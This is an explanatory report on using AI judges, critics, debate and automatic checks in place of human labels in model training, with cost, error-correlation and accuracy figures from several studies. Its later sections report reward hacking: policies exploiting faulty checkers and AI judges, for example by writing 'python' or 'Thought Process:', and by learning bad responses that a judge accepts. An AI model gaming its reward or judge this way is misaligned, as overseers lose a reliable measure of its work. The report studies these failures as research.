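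The probe is most useful when a developer can afford only a few hundred labels, such as from speakers of a less common language. If those speakers' preferences differ in a way the probe does not capture, using it to label another 50,000 pairs will repeat the error, which only new human judgements can correct.

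## Can AI evaluators and automatic checks take over from people?

AI evaluators and automatic checks can provide most of the judgments that training needs, at a small fraction of the cost of human ones. People still have to write the tasks, answers and criteria those judgments rely on, and find out when they are wrong.

### Labels from a model

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used a model instead of crowdworkers to label harmlessness. The labelling model read a conversation, a written principle and two responses, then answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. The team found that varying the principle between labels made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout. People still labelled helpfulness. The team trained one reward model on both sets of labels, and the rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

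*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. The 6 cents covered asking the model twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because models tend to favour one position. Lambert puts the 2026 cost at under 1 cent for an AI label and $1 to more than $10 for a human one. The $150 that pays for one expert comparison would buy about 15,000 AI labels on short responses.

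Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". AI labels have less random error than human labels but more shared error, though people also share biases, such as a taste for length and flattery. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark the same projects. When one model marked a project three times, its marks spanned 6 percentage points on average. The seven models' average marks for one writer's projects typically spanned 28 points. Asking the same model again therefore removes little of the error.

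Asking several models helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, so the panel was worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

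### Why agreement with people proves little

When developers have no trusted answers to check against, they usually test an AI evaluator by how often it agrees with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026).

Agreement with annotators can't show that a judge is better than people, because every human mistake the judge avoids counts as an error by the judge. If annotators are right 82% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them 82% of the time. A judge that shares the annotators' biases can score higher than a perfect one. In the goldfish example, where 70% of annotators prefer the padded poem, a judge that always chooses that poem agrees with them 70% of the time, while a perfect judge, which chooses the other poem, agrees 30% of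 the time.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using trusted labels from high-quality raters. The Google DeepMind team built an AI rater that searched the web to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual online worker and 80.6% for a majority vote of workers. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would have agreed with an individual worker only 69% of the time, so judging it by that agreement would have understated its accuracy.

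Alexander's study has no such trusted standard. He compared the models' marks with those teaching assistants had given 56 student projects, each graded out of 100 points.

| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
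| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

The teaching assistants may have been generous to students who were still learning. The models may have applied a strict rubric too literally, and they had no record of whether the students' code ran. The comparison doesn't establish whose marks were right.

How much the gap matters depends on what the marks are for. If a model marks everything 41 points too low, the error cancels when a developer compares two responses, but most students would fail if the pass mark were 50. Opus 5.5 was among the harshest graders, but its marks correlated most strongly with the teaching assistants' marks. Haiku 4.5's marks were closest to theirs on average but correlated least strongly.

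Alexander also took a project that the models had given 95% on average, made copies of it, and planted one fault in each. Six of the seven models gave zero to a copy that presented random numbers as earthquake data, while Haiku 4.5 gave it full marks. A false main finding in the headline lowered the average only to 92%. Some of this is due to the rubric, which spreads 108 points over 26 items, so a grader who noticed the fault might have deducted only a few points.

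Users' approval is no better a test of accuracy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a survey about the AAAI-26 conference, with 5,834 responses, rated AI reviews above human ones on technical accuracy and research suggestions, but they also had no answer key. *EuroExec* (2026) concludes that human evaluation is still best for open-ended business decisions, although it tested only one AI judge.

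### Sending people the doubtful cases

Developers can let an AI evaluator handle most items and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid samples that gave the most common verdict. They accepted that verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority vote otherwise.

People then had to judge only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and the workers on 71.3%, so using the workers' judgments for them raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. These sentences were harder for people too, but the AI's accuracy fell further. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

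This method cannot catch mistakes that the AI makes with confidence. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences that no worker reviewed. A developer also needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Critics that look for flaws

A model can also help human evaluators by pointing out flaws for them to confirm. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to do this for code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

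Annotators find it hard to tell which critique is better if they don't know what is wrong with the program. The team therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so that each program had a known flaw. To make sure the bugs were difficult, it asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. People agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

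Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone and included fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

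The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. If the critic worked, the rate should be higher for the responses it selected. Some of the difference may also be due to persuasion, since people could see the critique.

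McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the extra bugs caught led to a better policy, because the experiment would have been expensive. They also warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

Later experiments show that people can rely too much on AI help. Jain and colleagues showed workers different parts of the AI rater's output for the 280 doubtful sentences. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Using the majority votes of workers who had this help raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%.

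In a later round, when the workers had more experience, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that each system will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would otherwise miss.

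Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about unfamiliar science and technology, in three short turns per side. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when one copy of the model argued for a single answer. After debate, the accuracy of groups that used weighted voting rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

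These are large improvements from a low start, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the formula for fallible labels, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time provides less than 0.02 bits of information, and one that is right 65.3% of the time provides 0.07 bits. A developer would need many such verdicts to train a reward model, even if all the errors were random.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, and AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people. Jain and colleagues tried a single exchange of arguments and found no benefit.

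Whether debate helps may depend on what information the judge already has. Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge and debaters had the same information. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than training with ordinary AI feedback.

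### Rewards that need no judge

Developers now use verifiable rewards for much of AI models' training in mathematics and programming. An automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, so nobody has to judge it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that DeepSeek-R1 popularised this approach and that most open reasoning models now use it.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. The usual algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward (0.25) from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Each correct attempt then counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

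Automatic checks save a lot of money because they can use the same answer key for every attempt at a problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained models on about 12,800 problems, with 16 attempts per problem and three passes through the data. That training requires about 613,000 verdicts, and having people give them at $3.75 each would cost $2.3 million.

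If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. As models improve, developers therefore need harder problems with reliable answers, and much of the human work has shifted to producing them.

People make mistakes in this work too. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements.

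Automatic checks and AI judges also make mistakes. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct, often rejected because the checker did not recognise the response's language, format or notation. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. AI judges also tend to accept too many responses, and some have approved one consisting only of a colon.

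### How much error can this training tolerate?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much noise harms training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on the MATH-500 test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Zhu and Kang, however, call noisy data "destructive".

One reason is that some supposedly wrong training data included correct answers. An earlier study had found that training on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had missed some equivalent forms. After the correct answers were removed, a model trained on the remaining data scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one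 rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

The kind of error also matters. When a question's rewards are reversed, many different wrong answers earn a reward, so no single mistake is reinforced. Zhu and Kang instead rewarded wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The model already tended to make those mistakes, and it earned 149% more reward on average from them than from correct answers. Standard corrections for random noise did not help.

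The two sides' results are also closer than their conclusions. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with 50%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* similarly reports that most models do nearly as well with up to 30% wrong answers. Real errors did more harm. Training on the uncorrected BIRD examples, 62% of which were wrong, lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

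Some of the apparent tolerance of noisy rewards may be specific to Qwen. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could complete the text of 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before, so its scores could rise without it learning anything new from the rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

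The worst damage comes from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. The table gives examples from the survey.

| Error in the reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Performance collapsed |
| Unit tests that accepted some wrong programs | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
| Any response containing "python" accepted | Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker |
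| AI judge that accepted phrases typical of the start of an argument | 94% of responses became "Thought Process:" |

The policy did not exploit every loophole. In the controlled experiment with "python", a trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for training to reinforce it. The faulty unit tests also did little harm, because the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs they accepted. A checker's error rate on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the checker will do in training.

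### Rewards beyond mathematics and code

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks with no single correct answer. An AI judge checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets, often weighted by importance.

The judge and the rubric can both be wrong. In one medical experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of newly credited criteria that responses did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but other AI judges, comparing responses without the rubric, still preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of something they left out, which a better judge cannot fix. Training with rubrics written without reference answers also produced worse models, which scored 32.0 instead of 35.9 on HealthBench,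 OpenAI's medical benchmark.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) tried to avoid both labels and criteria by rewarding a model for responses to which a second model assigned high probability. The trained models beat their untrained versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, according to AI judges. The paper describes the method as matching DPO trained on preference labels, but the method won only 44% of direct comparisons with DPO. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A high-probability response can still be wrong, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training might simply make the model imitate the second model's style.

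### Checking the judges, and deciding what to value

A developer who knows an AI judge's error rates can correct an evaluation for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into its estimates. In the simplest version,

true share of good responses = (share accepted − F) / (T − F),

where T is the share of good responses that the judge accepts and F is the share of bad ones. If T is 90%, F is 20% and the judge accepts 62% of a model's responses, then 60% are good.

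Someone has to supply trusted verdicts to measure T and F, and keep supplying them as the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns to write bad responses that the judge accepts half the time, while the true share of good responses stays at 60%. The judge now accepts 74% of all responses, and the formula with the old rates estimates that 77% are good. Evaluators could discover that the true share hadn't risen only by getting new trusted verdicts on the policy's current responses.

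People may not have to check many items if they choose them well. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a model's most common answer was treated as correct. Without added labels, this training often collapsed because the model reinforced its own mistakes. In one study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

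Some questions have no correct answer apart from what people want. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that written principles make a developer's choices easier to inspect than ordinary RLHF does, which leaves them implicit in a mass of labels. But someone still has to decide, for example, how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful medical answer. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the more accurate judges of their own preferences, and that those preferences change. An AI evaluator may predict them well in familiar cases, but in a new situation the only way to check its prediction is to ask people.
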